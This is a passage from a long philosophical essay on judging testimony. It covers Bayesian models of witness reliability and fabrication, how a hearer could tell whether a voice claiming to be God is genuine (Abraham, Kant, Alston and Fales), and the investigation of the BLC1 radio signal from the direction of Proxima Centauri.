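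Babbage's argument also depends heavily on the witnesses being independent. Suppose that, if nobody came back to life, there is still a probability c that a trick or a conspiracy would make every witness say that somebody did. The likelihood ratio for the whole group then cannot exceed 1/c, however many witnesses there are. If c is one in a million, the odds of the one-in-a-billion revival never rise above about 1 to 1,000. The odds could reach even only if a shared cause of error were no more probable than the revival, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that about a crowd. The probability that Stewart was telepathic had a ceiling for the same reason, because more data of the same kind could not rule out an alternative explanation.

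### Trusting by default

Babbage assumes that each witness's testimony has some value as evidence. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to assume this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main positions. Reductionists think that trust in testimony must rest on other sources of knowledge, such as perception, memory and induction. A hearer therefore needs positive grounds for believing a speaker, for example that people in the speaker's position have usually been right. Anti-reductionists think that testimony can justify belief in its own right. Their view can be put as a default rule that a hearer is right to accept an assertion in normal conditions unless she has a special reason to object.

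The default rule fits ordinary life well. People who ask a stranger for directions can rarely check his honesty or competence, and most of what anyone knows about geography or medicine came from somebody else. But speakers can lie or make mistakes, and the rule doesn't require hearers to look for signs of either.

The two positions treat an astonishing report in similar ways. A reductionist will want to know how reliable the witness is about people returning from the dead, but nobody has a track record on that, and his honesty on other subjects helps only as far as it carries over. A defender of the default rule need not believe him either, because the rule is meant for simple exchanges on easily known matters, and a clash with what the hearer finds plausible can count as a special reason to object. The defender will then have to weigh the evidence too. In probabilistic terms, the remaining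 disagreement is mainly about how much reliability to grant a stranger before he has said anything surprising.

Much of this debate leaves out agreement between witnesses to isolate how much weight one person's word should carry. To deal with several witnesses, a hearer needs a way to revise her opinions of the event and of the witnesses at the same time.

### Witnesses who may be answering at random

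Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two well-known models of this. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann assume that a witness is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose answers have no connection with the truth. The hearer does not know which. Let h be the prior probability of the event, r the prior probability that the witness is reliable, and a the probability that a randomizer would report the event. After one report:

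P(event | report) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

P(reliable | report) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

The witness therefore loses credibility exactly when h is smaller than a, that is, when the event is less probable than a randomizer's reporting it. This explains why reporting that ticket 297 won the lottery doesn't lower a witness's credibility. The ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and someone who names one of the million tickets at random has the same chance of naming 297, so h and a are equal.

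A more awkward case is an event with a prior of 0.01, which randomizers report half the time. Each witness has an even chance of being reliable, and their reliabilities are independent. These numbers are illustrative:

| Agreeing reports | Probability of the event | Probability that the first witness is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
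| 6 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The first report nearly destroys the witness's credibility, but it also makes the event about three times as probable. As other people independently report the same event, the first witness regains credibility, and with six reports he is more credible than he was at the start. McGrew (2025) concludes more generally that testimony can substantially confirm an event even while it damages the witness's credibility, and that agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" the credibility one of them lost.

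A single report can be evidence both that an event happened and that the witness is unreliable. Robert Fogelin, another defender of Hume, describes a "reverse method", in which we respond to a fantastic report by reconsidering the speaker's reliability instead of accepting his story. His example is Henry, who claims to have met Woody Allen in a bookshop, sat next to Desmond Tutu on a plane and been stuck in a lift with Cindy Crawford. As the list grows, his friends stop believing any of it. Fogelin thinks the improbability of the whole list discredits Henry, and that because a miracle is at least as improbable, reporting one should discredit a witness in the same way.

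McGrew replies that Henry's case has a different structure. She assigns a prior probability of 0.01 to each meeting and to the hypothesis that Henry is an extravagant liar. He tells a given story with a probability of 0.8 if it is true or if he is a liar, and never otherwise. On these figures, his first story raises the probability of the meeting and the probability that he is a liar from 0.01 to about 0.50 each. Both can rise because the story rules out what was most probable beforehand, that Henry was honest and no such meeting had occurred. His second story raises the probability that he is a liar to 0.99 and lowers that of the first meeting to about 0.02, because each story supports only the meeting it describes, while both support the hypothesis that he is a liar.

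This pattern reverses when several independent witnesses report the same event. Each report supports the event, while explaining them all away requires a separate failure for each witness. McGrew seems right that we can learn little from Henry's fate about a single miracle report, and even less about a miracle with many witnesses. But if the witnesses share a hidden source, one failure may again be enough to explain all their reports.

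The other model, by Erik Olsson, allows for witnesses who are worse than useless. The hearer spreads her belief over every degree of reliability, from a witness who is always right to one who is always wrong. If M now stands for the average of that distribution, then

P(event | report) = Mh / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h))

When M falls below one half, an assertion counts as evidence for its opposite, as when a used-car dealer recommends one of two cars and the customer prefers the other. The hearer also revises the distribution, so a surprising report lowers M. Suppose M starts at two thirds, with the distribution that Merdes and colleagues use, and the same witness keeps repeating a claim with a prior probability of 0.01. If the hearer updates each time he makes the claim, its probability rises to 0.0198, then to 0.0202, and then falls to 0.0139. By the third time, M is below one half, so his report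 counts against the claim. That may be sensible with a known liar, but here her only evidence that he lies is that she found his claim implausible to begin with.

### Too odd not to be true

When witnesses are independent, an improbable report can end up more credible than a probable one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) call the reasoning behind this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" in *Testimony*.

Suppose one of N equally likely suspects committed a crime. Each witness is reliable with probability 1/2 and otherwise names a suspect at random. With 10 suspects, a witness names the culprit with probability 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, since a random answer is sometimes correct. With 100 suspects, the probability is 0.505. A single accusation is therefore slightly less credible when there are more suspects.

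Unlike a single accusation, agreement between two witnesses is more reliable when there are more suspects. With 10 suspects, both witnesses name the culprit with probability 0.55² = 0.3025, and both name the same innocent person with probability 9 × 0.05² = 0.0225. Agreement is therefore correct 0.3025 / 0.325 = 93% of the time. With 100 suspects, the probabilities are 0.2550 and 0.0025, so agreement is correct 99% of the time, even though each suspect was ten times less likely to be guilty beforehand. Two people choosing at random from a long list rarely make the same choice, so when they agree, it is probably because they both know the answer.

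This depends on false reports spreading over more possibilities as the list grows. In the table of agreeing reports, randomizers reported the event half the time however improbable it was, so a less probable event always ended up less credible. The result therefore depends heavily on how people choose what to make up. If two unreliable witnesses at a shrine would both tend to report a healing, because people expect healings there, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the suspect example suggests.

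### One fabricator behind both reports

The witnesses in the suspect example might not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both accusations come from a single fabricator, who picks a suspect at random and tells both witnesses the same story. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Suspects | One report | Two agreeing reports, certainly independent | Two agreeing reports, 10% chance of one fabricator |
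|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The odder report no longer has an advantage. With 10 suspects, the independent witnesses contribute 0.9 × 0.3025 = 0.272 to the probability of a correct agreement, and the fabricator, who accuses the right person one time in ten, adds 0.01, for a total of 0.282. The probability of any agreement is 0.9 × 0.325 + 0.1 = 0.3925, so the probability that an agreed accusation is correct is 0.282 / 0.3925 = 0.72.

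A longer list of suspects makes accidental agreement rarer, but two people repeating a fabricator's story will agree however long the list is. Agreement between two witnesses therefore raises the probability of a fabricator from 0.10 to 0.25 with 10 suspects and to 0.30 with 100. The fabricator is also less likely to name the culprit by chance when the list is longer. The two lists give equal results when the initial probability of a fabricator is a little over 0.06, so even a small suspicion of fabrication cancels the benefit of the longer list.

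If the fabricator can recruit any number of people, additional witnesses who agree can make the accusation less credible. Only about half of independent witnesses in this example know the answer, so a long run of unanimous accusations suggests fabrication, and the fabricator usually accuses the wrong person. With 10 suspects, the probability of guilt falls from 0.72 after two unanimous accusations to 0.64 after three, 0.38 after five and 0.12 after ten. An investigator would do better to find out whether the witnesses had met or read the same account, or to ask each one about details that a borrowed story would probably not include.

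### How people revise their trust

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people judge claims by their sources and sources by their claims. In one experiment, 99 people, recruited largely through Lund University, rated how convincing six claims were on a scale from 0 to 10. They then learned who was making each claim and rated it again. For example, some read that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others that drinking plenty is. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict.

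Reliable speakers raised the ratings by an average of 1.84 points, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. The drop fits Olsson's model better, since a randomizer's claim should not change the ratings. But participants first saw the claim with no speaker attached, so they may instead have given it some credit as an ordinary statement, then withdrawn that credit when they learned that it came from an addict.

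In a companion experiment, 131 people rated the speakers' reliability before and after reading their claims. Expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12, as both models predict.

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, added agreement among experts and a shared background. On average, their 100 participants gave a probability of 0.29 to the UK stock market crashing within six months and 0.77 to Norway's salmon population growing over five years. Three experts then said, one after another, that they were certain the event would happen. Trust in the first economist fell after that economist predicted a crash and recovered as the others agreed, much as in the Bovens–Hartmann model.

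Participants then imagined learning that all three experts had attended the same school and followed the same models. In one version the school had a bad reputation, and in the other an excellent one. The average ratings, from 0 to 1, were:

| Rating | After three reports | Same bad school | Same good school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market will crash | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Economists are reliable | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
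| Salmon will increase | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Biologists are reliable | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The bad school is weak evidence about dependence, because people would trust a badly trained expert less even if she were the only one. The good school is better evidence, because an excellent education should if anything make an expert more credible, yet belief in the crash fell by 0.10. Belief in the salmon fell by only 0.03. This suggests that a shared background matters more when belief rests mainly on the experts' agreement, though two scenarios can support only a tentative conclusion.

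### What the models leave unresolved

People may revise their trust in roughly this way without becoming much more accurate. Merdes and colleagues simulated hearers who received ten reports from one source and updated their beliefs after each. When the hearers began with no idea whether the hypothesis was true, those using either model were about as accurate as hearers who kept the same moderate trust throughout.

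Hearers in neither model learned to recognize a consistent liar, even though Olsson's model can represent one. A hearer who starts out mildly trusting comes to believe the lie, and then takes each repetition as evidence that the source is honest. Starting from neutrality doesn't help, because a hearer in Olsson's model whose average trust is one half learns nothing from what the source says. Some initial trust is therefore unavoidable in that model. Defenders of the default rule could cite this, but the simulation gives no reason to think the trust is deserved. Telling the hearers how often such hypotheses are true helped those in Olsson's model with some liars, but when the hypothesis was almost always true or almost always false, the hearers nearly ignored the reports.

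A hearer who updates her belief and her trust separately after each report can also reach different conclusions if the same reports arrive in a different order, because she loses track of the connection between belief and trust. Considering all the reports together avoids this, but Merdes and colleagues object that her initial estimate of reliability then determines the result, so she never really learns whom to trust. Their objection seems too strong. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a witness who contradicts himself loses all influence when the hearer considers his reports together, so what she learns about him does affect what she believes. But she still has to base her initial estimate of reliability on something other than the reports.

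Researchers usually estimate reliability from a track record. For a pregnancy test, they can compare its results with who turns out to be pregnant. They have no comparable set of confirmed and refuted resurrections on which to test a witness.

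## A voice that claims to be God

Someone who hears a voice claiming to be God has to decide who is speaking, if anyone is. Because she heard the voice herself, she doesn't have to consider whether someone else is lying about having heard it.

Philosophers often discuss this problem through the story of Abraham. In Genesis 22, God tells him to sacrifice his son Isaac as a burnt offering. Abraham ties Isaac up and takes the knife, and then an angel calls from heaven to stop him. Jewish, Christian and Muslim interpreters have mostly praised his obedience. The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought Abraham should have refused, because he could not know that the command came from God.

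In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) retells the story with an angel giving the command, and asks how Abraham could tell that it was an angel. He compares Abraham to a woman with hallucinations who said that people were giving her orders by telephone. When her doctor asked who was speaking, she answered, "He says it is God." Sartre writes that a voice might come from heaven, hell, the hearer's subconscious or an illness. Modern versions of the problem add other possible sources, such as aliens with advanced technology and the operators of a computer simulation in which the hearer unknowingly lives.

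A listener who correctly identifies the speaker may still misunderstand the message. In the Qur'an, Abraham learns of the sacrifice in a dream, and the medieval Muslim thinker Ibn Arabi believed Abraham had misinterpreted that dream (Mahboobi-Arani, 2025, *Kant's Critical Analysis of the Story of Abraham and the Near Sacrifice of Isaac*).

### Signs that any powerful agent could give

Suppose the hearer asks for a sign, and a hill splits in two in front of a crowd. The split is strong evidence that she did not imagine the voice. But it does not help her tell whether the voice is God or a demon who can also split hills, just as a familiar voice could not show whether the caller was the daughter or an impostor with cloning software.

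A more impressive sign would exclude weaker imitators. But anything a person can witness requires only finite power, so there could always be an agent with just enough power to produce it. The operators of a simulation are an extreme case, because they could produce any sign in the hearer's world by editing the program.

Displays of knowledge have the same limitation. An omniscient being could answer every question, including those that no computer program can answer. But the hearer can ask only a limited number of questions and check only some of the answers, so an imitator with a long enough list of correct answers would do equally well.

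Even proof of unlimited power would not show whether the speaker is good. Gel (2025), in *Who Knows!*, quotes the philosopher Stephen Law as saying that an evil and omnipotent being could easily deceive people into believing he is good.

Abraham could ask the voice a test question, as the Ferrari executive did, about the earlier conversations in Genesis in which God promised him a son. A correct answer would give him some reason to think he was hearing the same speaker again. However, a demon could have listened to those conversations. The speaker who made the promise could also have been an imitator, in which case a correct answer would show at most that the same imitator had returned.

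### Agreement with earlier teaching

Deuteronomy 13 describes a false prophet who announces a sign or wonder, which then happens, and who urges people to worship other gods. The Israelites must not listen to him, because God is testing their loyalty. They are therefore to give more weight to a prophet's teaching than to his signs, even when the signs come true.

This test assumes that the earlier teaching came from God. Evan Fales objects to that assumption in an exchange with fellow philosopher William Alston, published as *Does Religious Experience Justify Religious Belief?* Scripture gets much of its authority from past revelations, so using Scripture to check a new revelation begs the question unless something else supports the old ones. Fales accepts that miracles or successful prophecies could in principle provide that support.

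An impostor who knows that messages are tested against accepted teaching can pass by saying nothing unorthodox. The test still restricts him, because he can't lead people to other gods without failing it, but he can ask for money or for a war that the teaching permits. The test can also reject a true message from God, since any message that corrected a mistake in the accepted teaching would fail.

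The command to sacrifice Isaac would probably fail a broader version of the test. Just before the passage on false prophets, Deuteronomy condemns other nations for burning their sons and daughters as offerings. According to the Bible, Abraham lived before that teaching, but God had promised him descendants through Isaac. A suspicious hearer might conclude that the promise and the command came from different speakers. Mahboobi-Arani reports that Augustine reconciled the two by supposing that Abraham expected Isaac to come back to life. A faithful man may think that way, but it shows how far a hearer can go to make a troubling message agree with an earlier one.

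### Kant's test of moral content

Kant discussed Abraham in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) and again in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). In the later book he argues that even if God did speak to a human being, the hearer could never know that it was God, because nobody can recognize an infinite being through the senses. But the hearer can know that it was not God if the voice commands something contrary to the moral law. Such a voice must be an illusion, however majestic it seems. Kant says Abraham should have answered that he was certain he ought not to kill his son, but was not and never could be certain that the apparition was God.

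The test can therefore rule out God as the source but can't confirm him. According to Mahboobi-Arani, Kant thinks moral content is the only way to tell a divine miracle from a demonic one. The test assumes that people can know right from wrong without God telling them, and that God never commands what is wrong.

In *Religion*, Kant says that conscience requires certainty that an action is permissible before one does it, so his argument does not depend on an impostor being more probable than God. He rejects the view, which he associates with the Jesuits, that a probable opinion is enough. His main example is an inquisitor who sentences a heretic to death. *What Did Abraham Actually Know?* (Bernard, 2015) quotes Kant asking whether such a man was really as convinced of the revealed doctrine, "and also of its meaning", as he would have to be to kill someone for it. A person can be mistaken about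 a divine command whether they read about it in an old book or hear it directly.

Invented numbers show how the two parts of his view fit together. Suppose that before hearing the command, Abraham thinks the voice is nine times as likely to be God as an imitator. Suppose also that God would give such a command once in 10,000 times and an imitator once in ten. The command then changes the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of God to about 111 to 1 against. Kant would go further, because he thinks God would never give such a command.

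A reader who accepts Genesis cannot take that view, because in Genesis God does give the command. If God would test someone this way one time in 20, the odds are still 4.5 to 1 that the voice is God's. That leaves an 18% chance that Abraham would be killing his son for an impostor, and according to Kant he must refuse.

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, by contrast, admired Abraham for acting on a faith that goes beyond ordinary ethics. A hearer who agrees with Kierkegaard cannot use Kant's test, since God might give her an immoral command. Mahboobi-Arani argues that Kant worried about the effect on society, because if Abraham may break the moral law after hearing a voice, so may anyone else who claims to have heard one.

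An impostor can pass Kant's test by commanding only good actions, but then the hearer simply does what she ought to have done anyway. Years of good commands will not help the impostor get an evil one obeyed either, because Kant judges each command by its own content. The more serious weakness is that whether an action is right often depends on facts. If a voice tells a farmer to open a sluice gate to save the village downstream, when opening it will actually flood the village, the command looks good to him. Kant's test protects him only if he checks what the voice says about the water.

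Sartre agrees with Kant that no sign can prove where a voice comes from, but he rejects the fixed moral law that Kant relies on. In his view, Abraham decides for himself both whether the voice is an angel's and whether an action is good. Sartre seems right that Abraham cannot pass responsibility for the decision to the voice. But some answers can still be more reasonable than others, because Abraham may have good evidence that the voice is not an angel's even without proof of who is speaking.

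### Teresa of Ávila and lasting effects

Teresa of Ávila, a sixteenth-century Spanish nun, had visions and heard voices that she attributed to God. She also worried that such experiences might come from Satan or from what she called melancholy. Fales lists four of her tests. A genuine experience should improve the person's conduct and character and leave her at peace, remain vivid in memory, agree with Scripture, and have her confessor's approval. Fales notes that these tests would have helped protect a mystic from the Inquisition, which regularly accused mystics, especially women, of fraud or possession.

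He objects that the tests identify God only if Satan and natural causes can't produce the same results, and he finds no independent evidence that they can't. Presumably a demon could easily produce a vivid memory. Confessors could judge only by what they knew of the case, and some of Teresa's confessors at first thought her visions came from the devil.

Good effects on character are harder to dismiss, because some impostors would defeat their own purpose by producing them. A demon who wants to corrupt a nun gains little by making her humble and charitable for 40 years. He could be preparing a deception at the end, but the longer he waits, the more good he causes first. Aliens or simulation operators who don't mind whether she becomes a better person could produce the same effects without working against their own aims.

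Natural causes are harder to rule out than a demon. Someone who believes that God has spoken to her may become calmer and kinder because of that belief, even if she imagined the voice. To use invented figures, suppose lasting good effects follow 80% of the time if God spoke, 60% of the time if she imagined it, and 5% of the time if a malicious demon spoke. Good effects would then favour God over the demon by 16 to 1, but over her imagination by only 4 to 3.

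The timing also limits the test. Teresa could wait years to see how an experience had changed her, but Abraham had only three days, and the most important effect of obeying would have been Isaac's death.

Alston mentions another traditional test, which is whether the experience contains something the person would not have thought of on her own. It helps check whether the voice comes from the hearer's own mind, the possibility Teresa's test of effects handles worst. But an outside imitator could easily supply new ideas.

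### Alston and Fales on experiences of God

Alston doesn't claim that tests like these are conclusive. He thinks a person can be justified in believing that she has experienced God without first passing any of them. His main example is a Swiss man, quoted by the psychologist William James, who felt God's presence and a reply telling him to do God's will from day to day. The man reported no shape, colour or smell. (Alston confines his argument to experiences without sensory content, so a voice like the one in Genesis is not quite the kind of case he defends.)

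He relies on the philosopher Richard Swinburne's Principle of Credulity, which holds that someone who seems to perceive something may reasonably believe it is there unless she has a sufficient reason not to. For example, a person who seems to see an elephant in her front yard should believe it is there unless she has strong evidence that there are no elephants nearby or that her eyesight is faulty. The principle resembles the default rule for trusting testimony.

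Alston argues that if people needed independent proof before trusting an experience, they would have to doubt all their experience. Suppose someone defends her senses by saying that they help her make successful predictions, such as that milk will keep longer in the cold. She can find out that the prediction succeeded only by looking at or tasting the milk, so she is already trusting her senses. If people may trust sense perception without independent proof, Alston sees no good reason to demand such proof for the perception of God.

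Fales answers by imagining that he finds a cat dead and skinned on the lawn. The cat could have been skinned in several ways, so the body alone does not show how it happened. He would look for a bloody knife, test whether the blood is feline, check for fingerprints and find sober witnesses. Experiences can also have more than one cause, and a person perceives God only if God causes the experience in the right way. To support belief in God, the experience therefore has to survive similar checks, which Fales calls cross-checking. He argues that people learn to do this so automatically in ordinary perception that they don't notice. Someone who sees a refrigerator, for example, is using what she has learned about kitchens, light and solid objects.

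Alston calls this demand "epistemic imperialism", meaning that it applies the standards of one source of belief to another. People accept that someone is excited without expecting a second person to feel excited too. God could be present everywhere without everyone perceiving him, so other people's failure to notice him proves little. Fales replies that courts do not lower the standard of evidence for a conviction when a crime is hard to prove, and that people should likewise admit they do not know if God is too elusive to check.

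Fales also thinks natural causes explain these experiences better than God does. He cites the anthropologist I. M. Lewis, who found that mystics in many cultures use their experiences to seek justice for a marginalized group or to support a claim to leadership. He also cites research linking mystical experiences to small seizures in the brain's temporal lobes. Alston doubts that either explanation is general enough. Lewis concentrated on possession cults, and many people who report experiencing God were not in a trance.

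Alston also argues that a complete account of the brain would not rule out God. Brain events are the immediate cause of seeing a tree, but the tree is an earlier cause, and God might be an earlier cause of a religious experience in the same way. Fales objects that a believer could say the same about anything, even that God cracked his car radiator overnight to punish him for his sins. Alston is right that the brain research does not rule God out. But if a seizure would produce the same experience whether or not God was involved, the experience is little evidence that he was.

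Fales has the stronger argument about who is speaking. Under the Principle of Credulity, the hearer should accept that the speaker is God unless she has reason to suspect someone else. The principle doesn't establish that an imitator would have produced a different experience. Alston could fairly reply that the same is true of ordinary sight, because a powerful enough deceiver could fake everything anyone sees, and people sensibly ignore that possibility. But many religious traditions teach that deceiving spirits exist and sometimes pose as God, and a hearer who believes this can't dismiss the impostor as merely hypothetical.

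Both men agree that the experiences sometimes mislead. Alston mentions people who think they perceive God telling them to murder as many schoolteachers or postal workers as possible.

Fales thinks successful prophecy would be the best check. The prophecy would have to be specific, clearly made in advance, and about something unlikely that the prophet's followers could not bring about. Somebody outside the tradition would have to confirm that it came true. A fair test would also have to count the prophet's failures. Fales knows of no recorded prophecy that clearly meets these conditions, and he considers some biblical ones false, including Jesus's prediction in Matthew 16 that the Son of Man would return within the lifetime of some of his listeners. Many Christians interpret that passage differently.

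Even a perfect prophecy would show only that the message came from what Fales calls a "superhumanly prescient being", or that the prophet was wildly lucky. A demon with good foresight could be such a being. Simulation operators would not need foresight, since they could make the predicted event happen.

### Miracles in rival religions

In "Of Miracles", the essay that contains his maxim on testimony, Hume also argues that the miracles of different religions count against one another. Because religions make incompatible claims, a miracle offered as proof of one religion would also be evidence against the others and the miracles that support them. Hume compares this to a trial in which two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others swear that he was 200 leagues away at the time.

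The comparison is not exact, because the accused man can't have been in two places at once, while two miracles in different religions could both have happened. Hume mentions the report that the Roman emperor Vespasian cured a blind man in Alexandria. That cure doesn't contradict a healing at a Christian shrine. The two conflict only when people treat each cure as evidence of which god is real.

The damage depends on how often false religions produce miracle reports. Suppose there are ten religions, at most one of which is true. Each has a prior probability of 0.01, which leaves 0.90 for the possibility that none is. If a miracle report is 100 times more likely in a true religion than in a false one, a report from only one religion raises that religion's probability to 0.50. An equally good report from a second religion lowers the first religion's probability to 0.34, and reports from all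 ten lower it to 0.09.

The probability that one of the ten religions is true has now risen to 0.92, but this assumes that a report is 100 times more likely in a true religion than in a false one. The reports themselves make that hard to believe. At least nine of the ten reports come from false religions, so false religions evidently produce them often. If they do so 90% of the time, a report can be at most about 1.1 times more likely in a true religion, so it hardly favours any of the ten. This is the strongest form of Hume's argument, because it doesn't require the miracles to contradict one another.

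Believers can reply that the miracles of other religions were real but came from demons. Deuteronomy 13 allows for something similar. This reply defends the miracle reports, but it concedes that impostors perform convincing miracles, so believers can't use their own miracles to identify who caused them.

Fales makes a related argument about experiences. Christians experience Jesus, Hindus experience Brahman, the Dinka of South Sudan encounter a god called Flesh, and voodoo practitioners meet spirits called loa. Fales asks why, if natural causes explain the experiences that a Christian rejects, they don't also explain the Christian's own. One answer is that a single God appears to different people in different forms. They would then all be perceiving something real, but the specific content of each experience would be much less reliable.

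### Is God a simpler explanation than an imitator?

Once the signs no longer distinguish God from an imitator, the hearer's conclusion depends on how probable each was beforehand. People often try to judge that by asking which explanation is simpler, but they disagree about which one is.

One side says that "God did this" is a simpler explanation of the same events than "aliens did this to make it look as if God did", because the second hypothesis has to describe the God being imitated and then add the aliens and their plan. Gel also reports an argument by the philosopher Callum Miller that an unlimited property is simpler than a finite one. If a being has enough power to split hills but not planets, that limit seems to need an explanation that unlimited power doesn't.

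The other side measures simplicity by the length of a computer program, for example by halving a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. An omniscient being would know this about every program, so no program can fully reproduce what that being knows. A finite imitator, however complicated, could fit into a program of some finite length. This measure therefore gives God a prior probability of zero and any computable imitator a higher one.

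Defenders of God's simplicity reply that a theory about something infinite can be short, such as "The universe is infinite." But a short statement is not always a simple hypothesis. "God did it" uses one familiar word for a being with knowledge, purposes and a moral character, and it doesn't predict what the voice will say until someone specifies these. Opponents who measure simplicity by program length have a problem too. The hearer experiences only a finite number of words and signs, so a finite program could produce all of them even if God were speaking. That program describes only what she experiences, so its length doesn't show whether the speaker's knowledge goes any further. The two sides measure different things, and neither has shown that its measure gives the right prior for the speaker.

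The conjunction rule of probability does not show that "aliens exist and are imitating God" is less probable than "God exists", though some people hope to settle the matter this way. Under that rule, a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so this one can't be more probable than "aliens exist" or "somebody is imitating God". "God exists" is not one of its parts, since aliens could imitate a God who does not exist.

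Suppose, for illustration, that sufficiently powerful aliens exist with probability 0.01 and that, if they exist, the chance that they would send this hearer this message while posing as God is one in a million. The probability that both are true is 1 in 100 million. "God is speaking" is also a conjunction, because God must exist and choose to send this message. If the chance that he would send it, given that he exists, is also one in a million, then God is the more probable speaker only if the probability that he exists is greater than 0.01, which we can't determine from the rule about conjunctions.

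The traditional demon is different, because on most accounts God created him. The hypothesis that such a demon spoke therefore can't be more probable than God's existence, but it can be more probable than the hypothesis that God spoke. Someone who is 90% sure that God exists might think that God almost never speaks to people directly and that demons often pretend to be him.

The rule also partly supports the sceptic. "The God of Abraham is speaking" can't be more probable than "some powerful agent is speaking", because the first is one way for the second to be true. Evidence for a powerful agent therefore isn't automatically evidence for that God. But the rule doesn't show that the imitators are more probable than God. If powerful agents together have a probability of 0.001, God could account for 0.0009 of it.

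Gel proposes another way to break a tie, in reply to Law's argument that the evidence supports an all-powerful evil God as strongly as a good one. He argues that if two hypotheses are otherwise equal, people should prefer the one that gives them less reason to doubt everything they believe. An evil God would probably enjoy deceiving his creatures, perhaps by giving a man an imaginary family and then revealing that they never existed. A good God would want people to discover the truth and have real relationships. Gel compares this with physicists' reasons for abandoning a theory that implies most observers are isolated brains hallucinating a universe.

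The principle may be a good reason not to base one's life on the evil God hypothesis, but it is less clear that the principle lowers the hypothesis's probability. Gel suggests that a good creator is more likely to make reliable minds, but an evil one could make his victims believe that their minds were reliable. In any case, the principle offers little help against most imitators. If a demon copied God's voice once to see what Abraham would do, that would give Abraham no reason to doubt his eyesight or his memory of Isaac.

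## The 2019 radio signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri

Radio astronomers can test where a signal comes from by turning the telescope away from the supposed source and seeing whether the signal stops. On 29 April 2019, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia, also called Murriyang, recorded a faint tone near 982 MHz that seemed to pass this test. The tone appeared when the telescope pointed at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and not when the telescope pointed elsewhere.

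Breakthrough Listen, a project that searches for signs of technology beyond Earth, had found the tone, which became known as BLC1, for "Breakthrough Listen candidate 1". The project's own analysts later concluded that it came from human electronics. The alternative to an alien sender in this case was an ordinary technical cause rather than someone imitating an alien signal.

### How BLC1 passed the first filters

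The telescope observed Proxima Centauri for 26 hours over six days to look for stellar flares, and Breakthrough Listen searched the same data for signs of technology. *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) describes the search. The software looked for signals that were very narrow in frequency and checked how each one's frequency drifted over time.

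BLC1 was less than 4 Hz wide. Stars and gas clouds normally emit radio waves over a much wider range of frequencies, so a signal this narrow suggests a transmitter, though it could easily be a human one. Narrowness may also be weaker evidence against a natural source than it seems. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, cites a 2024 proposal that cold hydrogen clouds can produce narrow signals near 1,420 MHz. That is far from BLC1's frequency, but astronomers had long regarded such signals as distinctive of technology.

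Drift comes from the Doppler effect. If a transmitter accelerates towards or away from the receiver, the frequency that arrives changes steadily:

drift rate = frequency × acceleration / speed of light

BLC1's frequency initially rose by about 0.033 Hz per second, which corresponds to an acceleration of about 1 cm/s². A planet's rotation or orbit could produce that drift. A stationary transmitter on the ground near the telescope would normally show no drift.

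The last filter tested whether a signal depended on where the telescope pointed. Strong local transmissions leak into a dish from the side, so they usually remain visible wherever it points, while a signal from a star should vanish when the dish turns away. Breakthrough Listen usually alternates five minutes on the target with five minutes off it. The flare study instead spent 30 minutes on Proxima and then about five on a reference source, usually a quasar 13 degrees away.

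The software found 4,172,702 narrow signals. Only 5,160 of them appeared in repeated observations of Proxima and were missing from the reference observations made between them. Further filtering and inspection by eye eliminated all but BLC1.

### Ruling out known transmitters

Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, then investigated the survivor. They found it in five of the 30-minute observations, spread over five hours. (Smith and colleagues had given its duration as about two and a half.)

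The team first checked the equipment logs, which were normal, and then went back to the reference observations. These were shorter and noisier than the observations of Proxima, so the same signal would have looked about three times weaker in them. BLC1 averaged 18 times the noise level, so a constant source should still have shown up at about six times the noise. Eight of the nine reference observations showed no sign of it. The ninth contained a very faint tone near BLC1's frequency, but the tone didn't drift as BLC1 did, and the team called it inconclusive.

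Australian regulators had no registered transmitter at that frequency, which lies in a band reserved for aircraft, so the team considered moving transmitters. BLC1's frequency rose by about 400 Hz between its first and last appearance. To produce that rise, a vehicle transmitting at a constant frequency would have had to change its speed along the line of sight smoothly by about 440 km/h over five hours, which no plausible car or aeroplane does. The team also checked the orbits of known satellites and the positions of deep-space probes, and none matched. An asteroid passed within one degree of Proxima on the sky during the observations, but neither a transmitter on it nor a reflection from it would have produced the observed drift.

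Next they compared the drift with what they might expect from a signal coming from Proxima. The drift did not match the effect of the Earth's motion, but the motion of a planet orbiting Proxima could have made up the difference. They concede that this test cannot exclude an alien transmitter, which might be on any planet, in any orbit, or changing its frequency on purpose. Since such a transmitter could produce almost any drift, the drift they observed is little evidence for one.

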